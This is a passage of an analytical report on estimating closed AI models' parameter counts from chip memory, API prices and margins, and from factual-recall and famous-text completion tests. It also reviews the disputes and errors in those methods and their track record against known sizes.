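| 64 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 72 GB200s | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| 72 GB300s | 21 | 10.5 | 21 |

The forecaster next matches models to machines using release dates, price tiers, and news about which chips a company has bought, pairing the most expensive model with the largest machine. One such estimate puts Opus 4.8 at about 3 trillion total parameters, because Anthropic probably designed it for the Trainium machines. The same estimate pairs Claude Mythos 5, which costs twice as much per token, with GB300s and puts it at about 10 trillion.

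The estimates of active parameters come from a separate guess about how much computing power the company had for training and what model size would have used it best. They are 650 billion for Opus 4.8 and 1.3 trillion for Mythos 5.

The reasoning explains why developers might build larger models when new machines arrive, but several steps are weak. The number of bits per weight is usually unknown, and it changes the estimate by a factor of two. Developers may also prefer to stay within the memory limit, but they don't have to. DeepSeek served DeepSeek-V3 on eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes of memory each, where the rule allows 320 billion parameters at 8 bits. The model has 671 billion, too many to fit in one server even with no room for context, and DeepSeek spread it over many servers. A developer can also build a model far smaller than its machines allow, to save money or serve more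 customers.

Checking the estimate against prices adds less support than it seems to, because the check can't distinguish between two sizes that differ by a factor of 1.6. With 650 billion active parameters, Opus 4.8 would earn a gross margin of about 83–84% at typical usage, in line with estimates of over 80% from the research firm SemiAnalysis. With 400 billion, the margin would be 87–89%, which also fits those estimates.

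Forecasters who reason this way also disagree widely. Their estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 models have ranged from 300 billion to 2 trillion total parameters.

### How large is the markup?

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, including *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, narrow down one of the unknowns. According to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*, the filings show revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and compute and infrastructure expenses of $9.863 billion. Revenue was 1.72 times these expenses, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter.

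Sacra cautions that this ratio does not establish a gross margin, because the expenses include more than serving customers. But serving cannot have used more compute than Anthropic paid for in total, so on average customers paid at least 1.72 times the compute cost of serving them, a margin of at least 42% over compute. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces at their gross value. This suits a comparison with list prices, but some of the markup may go to the cloud companies.

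Analysts' estimates of the actual margin differ widely:

- PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%. The filings make this look low, since 52% of that quarter's revenue was left even after all compute and infrastructure expenses. Large costs of other kinds could reconcile the two.
- The economist DeLong, reconstructing the argument of Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) at SemiAnalysis, gives a rise from about 38% to over 70% within a year for inference alone.
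- Fireside Alpha (2026) reports a July estimate from SemiAnalysis of over 85% for the API. After Anthropic published its prospectus in October, Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, also gave a figure of 85%.

The API figure is the most relevant one for list prices, because subscribers can pay far less per token. A $200 monthly plan from Anthropic includes use that would cost around $8,000 through the API, according to Fireside Alpha. A company can lose money on the few subscribers who use their full allowance and earn it back from the rest, so CodeSOTA is wrong to conclude from a similar gap at OpenAI that list prices must be almost entirely margin. At an 85% margin, $8,000 of API use would still cost Anthropic $1,200 to serve, six times the subscription fee.

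The next table applies different margins to the earlier calculation for Opus 4.8.

| Margin | Price divided by cost | Most active parameters (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8.2 |
| 42%, the floor from the third-quarter figures | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is an upper bound, given the assumed hardware. The other rows apply an average margin to one kind of token from one model. Input tokens may well have a higher margin than output tokens, which would mean the true count is even lower.

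Margins also change quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute and infrastructure expenses. It also estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Its chips became more expensive on average while its tokens became cheaper, the opposite of what the formula predicts at a constant margin.

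### Bound, ranking or nothing

Price gives an upper bound on active parameters if the provider covers its costs and an outsider can narrow down what hardware it uses. The bound is most useful for a small host that rents chips at market rates and can't afford to sell at a loss. A company with billions of dollars from investors can sell below cost, in which case the bound may not hold.

Price is a reasonable way to rank models by size within one company's current range, if the models are similar and run in the same service mode. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 cost $10, $20 and $50 per million output tokens, and their sizes probably follow the same order. However, o3 and GPT-4o show that this kind of ranking can still fail. The ratio of output price to input price is even less informative. It is exactly five for all three Claude models and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna.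 Models of different designs are unlikely to have identical cost ratios, so the companies probably set at least one of the two prices by convention.

Price is close to useless for comparing model sizes between companies. In July 2026, PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) listed output prices from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. PitchBook attributes the high end to a premium for reliability, though size could also account for a twelvefold difference. Total parameters are even harder to infer, because a provider with enough users can spread the cost of storing and reading a very large set of experts across those users.

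## Can what a model remembers reveal its total parameters?

A model's speed and price depend on the machines that serve it, but the facts it can recall without searching the web are stored in its weights, so newer chips do not add to them. In 2026, two researchers used this recall to estimate models' sizes from text answers alone. One asked models obscure questions, and the other asked them for the next word in passages from famous books.

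### Why facts take up parameters

Much of what a language model does follows rules, which take less space to store than all the cases they cover. A model that has learned to add, for example, doesn't need to store every sum. But it has to store arbitrary facts individually, because nothing about the town of Eliot, Maine, implies that it was founded in 1810. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) is based on this difference. (This is Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI, not the Li who writes about chips for Epoch AI.) If a founding year could be any of about 500, specifying it takes about 9 bits, and a better architecture can't reduce that.

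Experiments that Li cites put the capacity of transformers at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. One measured about 2 bits using invented facts, and another measured about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. At those rates, a founding year takes up the capacity of about three to five parameters. If someone could list everything stored in a model, they could divide the total bits by the capacity per parameter to get a lower limit on the model's size.

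Nobody can make such a list. A test of 1,400 questions worth 9 bits each covers only 12,600 bits, which would fit in a few thousand parameters, so the strict limit is useless for any test of practical length. The method relies on a statistical pattern instead. Some facts appear in the training text far more often than others, and models mostly learn the common ones. A model that can recall a very obscure fact has probably also stored a huge number of less obscure ones, all of which take up capacity. Theory doesn't give the amount of capacity models use in practice, so Li measured it on open models.

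### The questions

The test has seven tiers of 200 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones. About 82% of what it wrote fell into the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty the prompt asked for. A model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know, so Li took most of the harder ones from outside sources: 557 from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from records of computer scientists and their papers.

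Six models of increasing capability determined the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the weakest model that answers it correctly, and to tier 7 if none does. Li dropped questions that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, since these were often ambiguous.

The table shows the share of each tier that two models answered correctly in the revised version of the test.

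| Tier | First model to answer correctly | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 51% | 99% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Research field of Peter Druschel | 26% | 96% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 3% | 95% |
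| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Research field of Jeffrey Helt | 1% | 67% |
| 7 | None | Country where Tadekho Hill is located | 1% | 20% |

A model's accuracy is the unweighted average of its seven tier scores, which is about 39% for Llama 3.1 8B and 83% for GPT-5.5. Questions about researchers also ask for a paper, system, institution or co-author linked to the person, because a model could otherwise guess a popular field. An answer with the right field but none of these details gets half a point. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers.

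### From accuracy to parameters

Each tier separates models within a certain range of sizes. Averaged together, the seven tiers give something close to a straight line when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of total parameters. The revised paper fits this line to 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(*N*) + 0.242,

where *N* is the total parameter count in billions. Size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy between these models (*R*² = 0.910). To estimate an unknown model's size, an outsider solves for *N*:

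*N* = 10^((accuracy − 0.242) / 0.159).

Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.392. The exponent is 0.150 / 0.159 = 0.94, so the estimate is about 9 billion parameters, close to the true 8 billion. GPT-5.5 scored 0.826, which gives an exponent of 3.67 and an estimate of 4.7 trillion.

Because accuracy is in the exponent, small differences in accuracy greatly change the estimated size. One percentage point, or about 13 questions, changes the estimate by 16%, and five points change it by a factor of two. If GPT-5.5 had scored 77.6%, the formula would have given 2.3 trillion parameters, and a score of 87.6% would have given 9.7 trillion.

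Li's 90% prediction interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. That range corresponds to only about eight points of accuracy in either direction, and a change in how readily a model answers could easily shift its accuracy by that much.

### Total or active parameters?

Decode speed and price left it unclear whether an estimate was closer to a model's total or active parameters. Factual recall tracks the total more closely. Among 41 open mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall accuracy, while active parameters explained 41%. This makes sense if the experts store different facts, since training can put a fact into an expert that most tokens never use.

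DeepSeek-V3 is a good example. It has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, and Li's formula gives 642 billion.

The comparison between 67% and 41% exaggerates the advantage of total parameters. The active counts of these models mostly lie between about 10 and 40 billion, which leaves little variation for a line to explain. Total parameters had only a slightly smaller typical error in the first version of the test, a factor of 1.49 compared with 1.69 for active parameters.

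### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of the paper, which appeared in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 3.2 to 29 trillion. The figure spread quickly on social media. Two outside researchers then reran the published code and found two serious problems.

The first problem was in the scoring. The original test took off a point for every wrong answer and gave zero for a refusal, so according to the paper, a model that guessed badly could get a negative score in a tier. But the code raised every negative tier score to zero, and the paper didn't mention this.

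This undocumented floor raised small models' scores far more than large ones'. On the revised data, SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, answered 6% of tier 5 correctly and 94% wrongly, for a tier score of −88%. Setting its negative tier scores to zero raises its overall score by 61 points, from −39% to 22%. GPT-5.5 gains only 7 points, because only its tier 7 score is negative. Raising the small models' scores flattens the line, so a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

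The second problem was that the reviewers judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. Many of these used a name shared by several researchers or places. Newer surveys had changed the answer to one question, about the highest peak in Bangladesh.

After removing the floor and the flawed questions, the reviewers got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They used this result to show that reasonable choices could change the answer more than sixfold, not to claim that 1.5 trillion is the true size.

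In a public reply, the paper's author agreed that no single figure was defensible and acknowledged that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without any review. He also listed estimates for different combinations of penalty, floor and reference models. Those for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

The revised paper, from mid-2026, removes the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative and the floor makes no difference. The revision also leaves out 89 ambiguous questions and reports its main estimates with intervals. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is the 4.7 trillion parameters calculated above. The lower end of the new interval happens to equal the reviewers' central estimate.

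### What survived on each side

The revised paper tabulates results for different scoring rules. The rule the reviewers preferred, with a one-point penalty and no floor, still puts GPT-5.5 at 1.5 trillion parameters, but it predicts the sizes of open models poorly, with an interval factor of 5.4 instead of 3.2. Eight of the 11 distinct rules in the table have a factor of 3.4 or less, and they put GPT-5.5 between 2.2 and 4.9 trillion. If GPT-5.5 follows the same line as open models, a few trillion is a better-supported estimate than either 1.5 or 9.7 trillion.

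The scoring explains only part of the change since April. Even under the original rule, with its penalty and floor, the estimate for GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell from 8.8 trillion parameters in the first version to 4.9 trillion in the revised one. That drop presumably comes from changes to the questions or to the set of open models. The estimate needs a wide interval because such changes can nearly halve it.

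The reviewers thought the basic idea was sound. They also tested another of the paper's main findings, that newer models recall no more rare facts than older models of the same size, and it held up under every variation they tried. This matters because outsiders have to estimate a new closed model's size by comparing it with open models of various ages. Scores on reasoning tests would be a poor basis for that comparison, because open models of a fixed size have gained about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

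The revised paper finds a gain in recall of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out rapid improvement but are consistent with a gain as high as 0.33 points a month. Over two years that would add about eight points, enough to make a new model look three times as large as an old one of the same size.

### Errors on open models

Li left some open models out of the fit because they refused too many questions or later training had damaged their recall. On all 100 open models with known sizes and release dates, *R*² falls from 0.910 to 0.815. An outsider can't know whether a closed model would have been excluded.

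The results list an estimate for each of these 100 models. Fourteen are off by more than a factor of 3.2, which is the 90% interval and should miss about ten. That is fairly close, but some of the errors are very large, and 11 of the 14 are underestimates. For example, the formula gives 16 billion parameters for MiniMax-M1, which has 456 billion.

DeepSeek's two V4 models show that the errors can also reverse a ranking. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but is estimated at 1.5 trillion. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but, with reasoning off, is estimated at 181 billion. The estimate for Flash doesn't violate the storage limit, since 284 billion parameters could hold over 500 billion bits. The overestimate shows that models normally use only part of their capacity for facts of this kind, so a developer can add many more of these facts without making the model larger.

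The paper's account of its errors is not fully reliable. The text lists Nemotron-70B as one of the worst cases, with an estimate of about 490 billion parameters, but the results table gives 86 billion for the same model.

### Completing famous sentences

Nikolić's method, published in May 2026, measures memory of wording instead of facts. It uses 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, *Moby Dick*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Almost every large training set contains these texts, often many times, so differences in recall should come mainly from the models rather than their training data.

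The data give some support for this assumption. If all developers' training data contain the texts in similar proportions, the same texts should be easy for every model to complete. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.91 for the famous texts (1 would be perfect agreement) but only 0.43 for four obscure ones.

The program takes a passage of 4 to 24 words from a random point in a text and asks the model for the next word. It does this at 100 points for each of six passage lengths. To avoid penalising a model for responding poorly to a particular wording, it asks each question in five ways and counts the answer as correct if any of the five replies is right. This takes 123,000 prompts per model, including those for the four obscure texts.

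For each combination of famous text and passage length, Nikolić measures the model's accuracy and how far it exceeds the model's accuracy on the obscure texts. This difference is meant to separate memory from a general ability to guess words. This gives a profile of 444 numbers per model, which Nikolić uses in two ways.

The first is a fitted curve. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, reduces each profile to the single score *z* that best separates the models. Nikolić then fits parameters against this score for 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

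parameters in billions = 41.18 × exp(0.62*z*).

When each model in turn was left out of the fit, its estimated size was always within a factor of two of its true size. Nikolić therefore halves the estimate and treats the result as a lower bound.

The second compares two models head to head. For each text, the program averages the difference in their accuracy over the six passage lengths, which gives 37 differences. If neither model were better, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The program flips the signs in many combinations and checks how often the total is as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, it labels the more accurate model as larger. It flips all the results for a text together because a model that has seen *Hamlet* unusually often will do well on it at every passage length. Among the 19 dense models, about 91% of these labels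 were correct.

To bound an unknown model's size, the program finds the largest dense model that the unknown model beats. The final bound is the higher of the two results.

### How good are the lower bounds?

Nikolić tested the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models and reports that none of the bounds exceeded the model's true parameter total. The bounds were loose, ranging from 11% of the true total for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro to 86% for WizardLM-2 8x22B. The median was about 31%, so a typical model was roughly three times as large as its bound.

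The highest of these lower bounds may not be valid. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters and gives it a bound of 151 billion. Its name suggests that it is built on Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters according to Li. If so, the bound is too high, and 15 of the 16 bounds hold.

Li's data also weaken the argument for the bounds. Nikolić reasons that a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each word, so it can't store more knowledge than a dense model with the same total. But in Li's data, mixture-of-experts models score slightly higher on knowledge than dense models with the same total, by two to four points. Halving the estimate leaves a margin for such differences, but the head-to-head comparison has none, and each unknown model gets 19 chances to beat a larger one by luck.

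Even before halving, the fitted curve underestimated 15 of the 16 models. Recall of famous passages therefore seems to depend less on total parameters than recall of rare facts does. This may be because even small models have room for the best-known lines of *Hamlet*, so the extra capacity of many experts makes less difference.

### The two methods side by side

The next table compares the results for four closed models. The Li figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo come from applying the revised formula to their published accuracies. The last column is Nikolić's estimate before halving.

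| Model | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion – 3.4 trillion | 111 billion | 163 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion – 5.1 trillion | 433 billion | 866 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 15–157 billion | 405 billion | 572 billion |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 245 billion | 77–785 billion | 9 billion | 17 billion |

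The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are compatible, since lower bounds of 111 and 433 billion parameters, respectively, are consistent with totals over a trillion. A tenfold gap like the one for GPT-5.4 is not unusual for this kind of bound. For MiMo-V2-Pro, the curve gave 198 billion when the true total was 1 trillion. If the curve underestimates GPT-5.4 by the same factor, its estimate of 163 billion would correspond to about 820 billion, well inside Li's interval.

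The gap is much larger for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's, which is harder to explain. With reasoning off, Li's test puts Opus 4.6 at 1.3 trillion parameters, only slightly above GPT-5.4, while Nikolić's curve puts it at more than five times the size of GPT-5.4. Nikolić takes the low figures for OpenAI's models to mean that the company has stopped adding parameters and improves its models in other ways, and points out that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have the same bound of 111 billion.

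But this is weak evidence that the three models are the same size. A bound from the head-to-head comparison is always the size of one of the 19 reference models, and 111 billion is the size of Cohere's Command A. Any model that beats Command A but nothing larger gets this bound. For the same reason, no bound can exceed 405 billion, the size of the largest references. Two Claude Sonnet models and Gemini 3 Flash all have that bound.

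OpenAI may also train its models not to recite long texts, for copyright reasons. Nikolić acknowledges that such training would make a model look smaller. Alternatively, OpenAI's training data may contain more of the facts that Li asks about. Neither paper has evidence that settles the matter.

The two methods contradict each other on Claude Sonnet 4, where Nikolić's lower bound is more than twice the top of Li's interval. The most likely reason is that Sonnet 4 refuses to answer many of the questions.

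### When a model won't answer

One of the five versions of Nikolić's prompt tells an unsure model to give its best guess, whereas Li's questions about researchers tell the model to say so if it doesn't know the person. Given Li's instruction, a cautious model refuses even when it has a fair idea of the answer, and a refusal scores zero. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%.

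Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, two open models from Nous Research, each have 405 billion parameters and refuse many of the harder questions. Li's formula estimates 22 billion parameters for Hermes 3 and 58 billion for Hermes 4. Nikolić's curve gives estimates within a factor of two of the true size for both.

Refusals also explain why Li's estimate for Claude Opus falls from 892 billion parameters for Opus 4.5 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8. The table shows how the two models responded to tier 5.

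| Response to tier 5 questions | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72% | 41% |
| Wrong | 9% | 4% |
| Refused | 19% | 55% |

When the models answered, Opus 4.5 was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.8 was right 91% of the time. The main difference was that Opus 4.8 answered fewer questions. Greater caution is a simpler explanation for this than having three quarters fewer parameters, though the results don't prove that the model knew the answers it withheld.

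Li therefore calls the estimates for such models lower bounds, so the upper end of the interval, 753 billion for Opus 4.8, has no clear meaning. The forecast based on chip memory put the same model at about 3 trillion parameters. The test can't rule that out, because the model declined to answer most of the questions.

Penalising wrong answers would correct for this bias but introduce another. As the penalty rises from zero to two points, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to refuse, rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which guesses freely, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. The fit to open models is about equally good with either penalty, so it isn't a basis for choosing between them.

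### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning before answering can change a model's score even though its weights stay the same. In the best example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34% of tier 5 questions correctly and refused 64% with reasoning off, but answered 84% correctly with reasoning on. Its overall accuracy rose by 17 points, which raised its estimated size from 181 billion to 2.2 trillion parameters, compared with a true size of 1.6 trillion. Many of the answers must already have been in the weights, so this is also the clearest evidence that refusals can hide knowledge.

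Such large effects are unusual. Across 30 pairs of results with and without reasoning, the average gain was 2.3 points, and reasoning did not help in 12 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, apparently because it refused more often. Li found that the gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared in tier 7, so reasoning seems to help a model retrieve stored facts but doesn't supply missing ones.

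Li reports the higher-scoring variant of each model, which makes sense if refusals are the main problem. Nikolić requires reasoning to be off, because a model that reasons first might infer the next word instead of recalling it. This requirement excludes models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose users can't turn reasoning off. Li's test would still work on these models, though neither paper covers the GPT-6 generation.

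An answer could also come from a web search that the user can't see. Li thinks this is unlikely for the models tested, because none got more than about 28% of tier 7 right, and a search engine should do much better. The test needs this check every time, since a hidden search tool would make a small model look much larger than it is.

### Beyond the largest open models

Few open models are large enough to show whether the line continues above 1 trillion parameters. Li's largest references are DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion, and several versions of Kimi K2 at about 1 trillion. The estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 is about three times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which can itself be estimated at anywhere from 181 billion to 2.2 trillion. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would extend the range, but the revised calibration doesn't include it.

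Most of the question tiers are also too easy to separate the largest models. GPT-5.5 answered at least 95% of questions correctly in every tier up to the fifth, so only tiers 6 and 7 can distinguish it from a larger model. On tier 6 it scored 67%, compared with 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning. If GPT-5.5 had matched DeepSeek's score on tier 6, with its other scores unchanged, its estimated size would have fallen from 4.7 trillion to about 3.1 trillion parameters.

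Much of the result depends on Tier 6, which is an odd basis because it consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer and Kimi K2.5 could not. Li excludes the Gemini 3 models from the main estimates for this reason, but selecting questions this way could also favour any other model whose training data resemble Google's.

The questions also cover a narrow range of subjects. About 43% of those in the three hardest tiers are about computer scientists. Li found that models were much more likely to recognise a researcher who had created a well-known tool, even if the researcher had few citations, because tutorials and documentation repeat the name. Training a model on more technical text will therefore raise its estimated size without adding any parameters.

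The questions may not stay useful for long either. The paper announces the release of the full set but also advises keeping it private so that models can't train on it. Anyone repeating the test on a future model would be safer with new questions, which Li says take a few hours of computing to produce.

### Distillation and deliberate forgetting

Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a practice called distillation. This could make the small model look too large if the larger model's answers contain many rare facts. The open models show little sign of this so far. Li's test estimates 119 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but it also estimates 113 billion for Llama 3.3 70B, which did not have that training. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also distilled from R1, the estimate is only 16 billion. However,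 DeepSeek aimed to pass on reasoning, so these models don't show what would happen if a larger model wrote most of a smaller one's training text.

A developer could also deliberately train a model to store few facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders before training. A sentence about Barack Obama, for instance, would refer only to a numbered person, so the model could learn the grammar and the reasoning but not who did what. They trained each model twice, with and without the names, using the same design and amount of data.

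Without any reference text, the models trained without names did little better than chance on factual questions, whatever their size. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, these models did slightly better than their ordinary counterparts. Cohen and colleagues tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a leading model. If it did, a developer whose products look up facts would have a commercial reason to use it. Li's formula would then give a tiny parameter count for a model that might be very large.

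## How accurate have outside estimates proved to be?

Most of the error figures so far come from open models, whose sizes the researchers already knew. An estimate for a closed model can be checked against a size reported later, but few have been, and the reported size is sometimes just another guess.

### What counts as the true size

Released weights are the best evidence of a model's size, because anyone can count them. xAI released the weights of Grok 2, which total roughly 270 billion parameters, in August 2025, about a year after the model's launch. A developer's own written figure, or its confirmation of someone else's, is nearly as good, though the figure may be rounded or it may be unclear exactly which version of the model it refers to.

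An executive's remark is weaker evidence of a model's size. Executives usually know the number, but they may speak loosely, and a large number can impress investors. An anonymous leak may be accurate, but outsiders can't check who supplied it or what it describes. A figure in a paper written without inside knowledge is itself an estimate, so it can't be used to measure the accuracy of other estimates.

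Each estimate's score is the estimate divided by the true size. For a model with a trillion parameters, an estimate of 500 billion scores 0.5 and an estimate of 2 trillion scores 2, and both are wrong by a factor of two. An interval holds if it contains the true size. A lower bound holds if it doesn't exceed the true size, and it is more useful the closer its score is to 1.

Testing a method on a model whose size is already public can still be fair, provided the method doesn't use that size. But the researcher could have noticed a bad result and adjusted the method, which isn't possible when the estimate is published before the size is known.

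The next table shows how accurate the estimates were for models that OpenAI or xAI kept closed, and for others that Li's revised results list without a size. Where Li gives no estimate, the figure comes from applying the revised formula to the published accuracy. The table also includes Nikolić's lower bounds for three of the same models for comparison.

| Model | Method and date | Estimate | Reference size | Evidence for the reference | Score | Interval or bound held? |
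|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Benchmark matching, 2021 | 350 million | 350 million | Confirmed hidden dimension | 1.0 | None given |
| babbage | Benchmark matching, 2021 | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | Confirmed hidden dimension | 1.0 | None given |
| Five OpenAI models | Logit bias, 2024 | Hidden dimension only | Same | Developer's confirmation | 1.0 | None given |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | Knowledge test, 2026 | 444 billion | 397 billion | Developer's model card | 1.1 | Yes |
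| Qwen3.5 Flash | Knowledge test, 2026 | 84 billion | 35 billion | Developer's model card | 2.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | Famous texts, 2026 | At least 27 billion | 35 billion | Developer's model card | 0.77 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Knowledge test, 2026 | 152 billion | 671 billion | Released weights | 0.23 | No |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Famous texts, 2026 | At least 405 billion | 671 billion | Released weights | 0.60 | Yes |
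| MiMo-V2-Pro | Knowledge test, 2026 | 296 billion | 1 trillion | Published size | 0.30 | No |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Famous texts, 2026 | At least 111 billion | 1 trillion | Published size | 0.11 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | Knowledge test, 2026 | 2.1 trillion | 3 trillion | Executive's remark | 0.70 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | Knowledge test, 2026 | 2.0 trillion | 3 trillion | Executive's remark | 0.67 | Yes |
| GPT-4 | Knowledge test, 2026 | 620 billion | 1.8 trillion | Leak | 0.34 | Yes |

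The table has no rows for estimates based on response time, decode speed, price or chip memory. People have used price, speed and chip memory to estimate the sizes of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, but the developers have not confirmed any of those sizes. These methods therefore have no track record on closed models.

### The predictions that came first

In May 2021 Leo Gao, of the open research group EleutherAI, published *On the Sizes of OpenAI API Models*. OpenAI was selling access to four models, ada, babbage, curie and davinci, without giving their sizes. Gao ran them on standard language tests and compared the results with the scores Brown and colleagues had published for GPT-3 models of known size. Their scores lined up with those of the models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, respectively.

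Nearly three years later, the confirmed hidden dimensions of ada and babbage matched the two models Gao had picked out of eight, so those picks were almost certainly right. Carlini and colleagues did not measure curie or davinci.

Gao's method worked because OpenAI had published both sizes and scores for the family these models came from. OpenAI has not published a list of both for its current models, and comparing them with other developers' models doesn't work because reasoning test scores for models of a given size improve so quickly.

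Among outside estimates for closed models as recent as GPT-3.5 Turbo, only the logit-bias measurements have all proved correct. But they gave only hidden dimensions, and OpenAI blocked the method in March 2024. The successful estimates therefore all concern models from before that date, and they relied on methods that would not work on OpenAI's leading models today.

### How the knowledge test did

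Li checked the knowledge test by leaving out one open model at a time, refitting the line to the other 92 and estimating the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%.

The April version of the paper, with its undocumented scoring floor, did almost as well. Its median error was a factor of 1.59, with 68.5% of estimates within a factor of two and 87.6% within a factor of three. Yet the two versions put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion and 4.7 trillion parameters. Leaving out one open model at a time tests how well the line fits open models, but not whether it still holds for a closed model that scores higher than any of them.

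The four models in the table with published sizes are a harder test, since Li treats their sizes as unknown. Alibaba's model cards describe Qwen3.5 Plus and Flash as hosted versions of open models with 397 and 35 billion parameters. Both sizes fall inside Li's 90% intervals, but those of DeepSeek V3.1 and MiMo-V2-Pro fall outside. If the intervals were the right width and the errors were independent, two or more misses out of four would happen about one time in 20. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, though, and MiMo-V2-Pro's true size of a trillion parameters is only just above its interval's upper limit of about 950 billion.

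The estimate for DeepSeek V3.1 was much further off, and the results for related models suggest why. Five models in the results share DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter design, so a perfect test would estimate the same size for all of them.

| Model | Estimate (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 793 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 642 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 422 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 152 | 0.23 |
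| DeepSeek V3.1 Nex-N1 | 8 | 0.01 |

These DeepSeek models differ in their later training, but at least some of them seem to share underlying knowledge. Li looks at obscure questions that two models both get wrong and counts how often they give the same wrong answer. Models from different developers almost never do. V3 and V3.1 give the same wrong answer to 23% of the questions they both miss, and V3.1 and V3.2 to 33%, which suggests that DeepSeek continued training one base model rather than training a new one from scratch.

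V3.1 also declined many more questions, including about three fifths of those in tier 5, compared with about a fifth for V3. Someone who saw only the estimates might have concluded that DeepSeek had replaced V3 with a model a quarter of the size.

The same thing probably happened to MiMo-V2-Pro. Xiaomi's smaller MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, but the revised formula estimates 348 billion for Flash and only 296 billion for Pro. In the April results, penalising wrong answers lowered Pro's score by only 3 points and Flash's by 10. Flash was evidently guessing where Pro declined to answer, and the revised test no longer rewards declining.

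April's scoring had ranked the two models correctly. Based on models with similar scores, it would have put Pro at about 1.2 trillion parameters, much closer to its actual size than the revised figure.

### Musk's figures for Grok

Elon Musk told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That was twice the size of either Grok 3 or Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for each. Grok 5 was still in training at the time.

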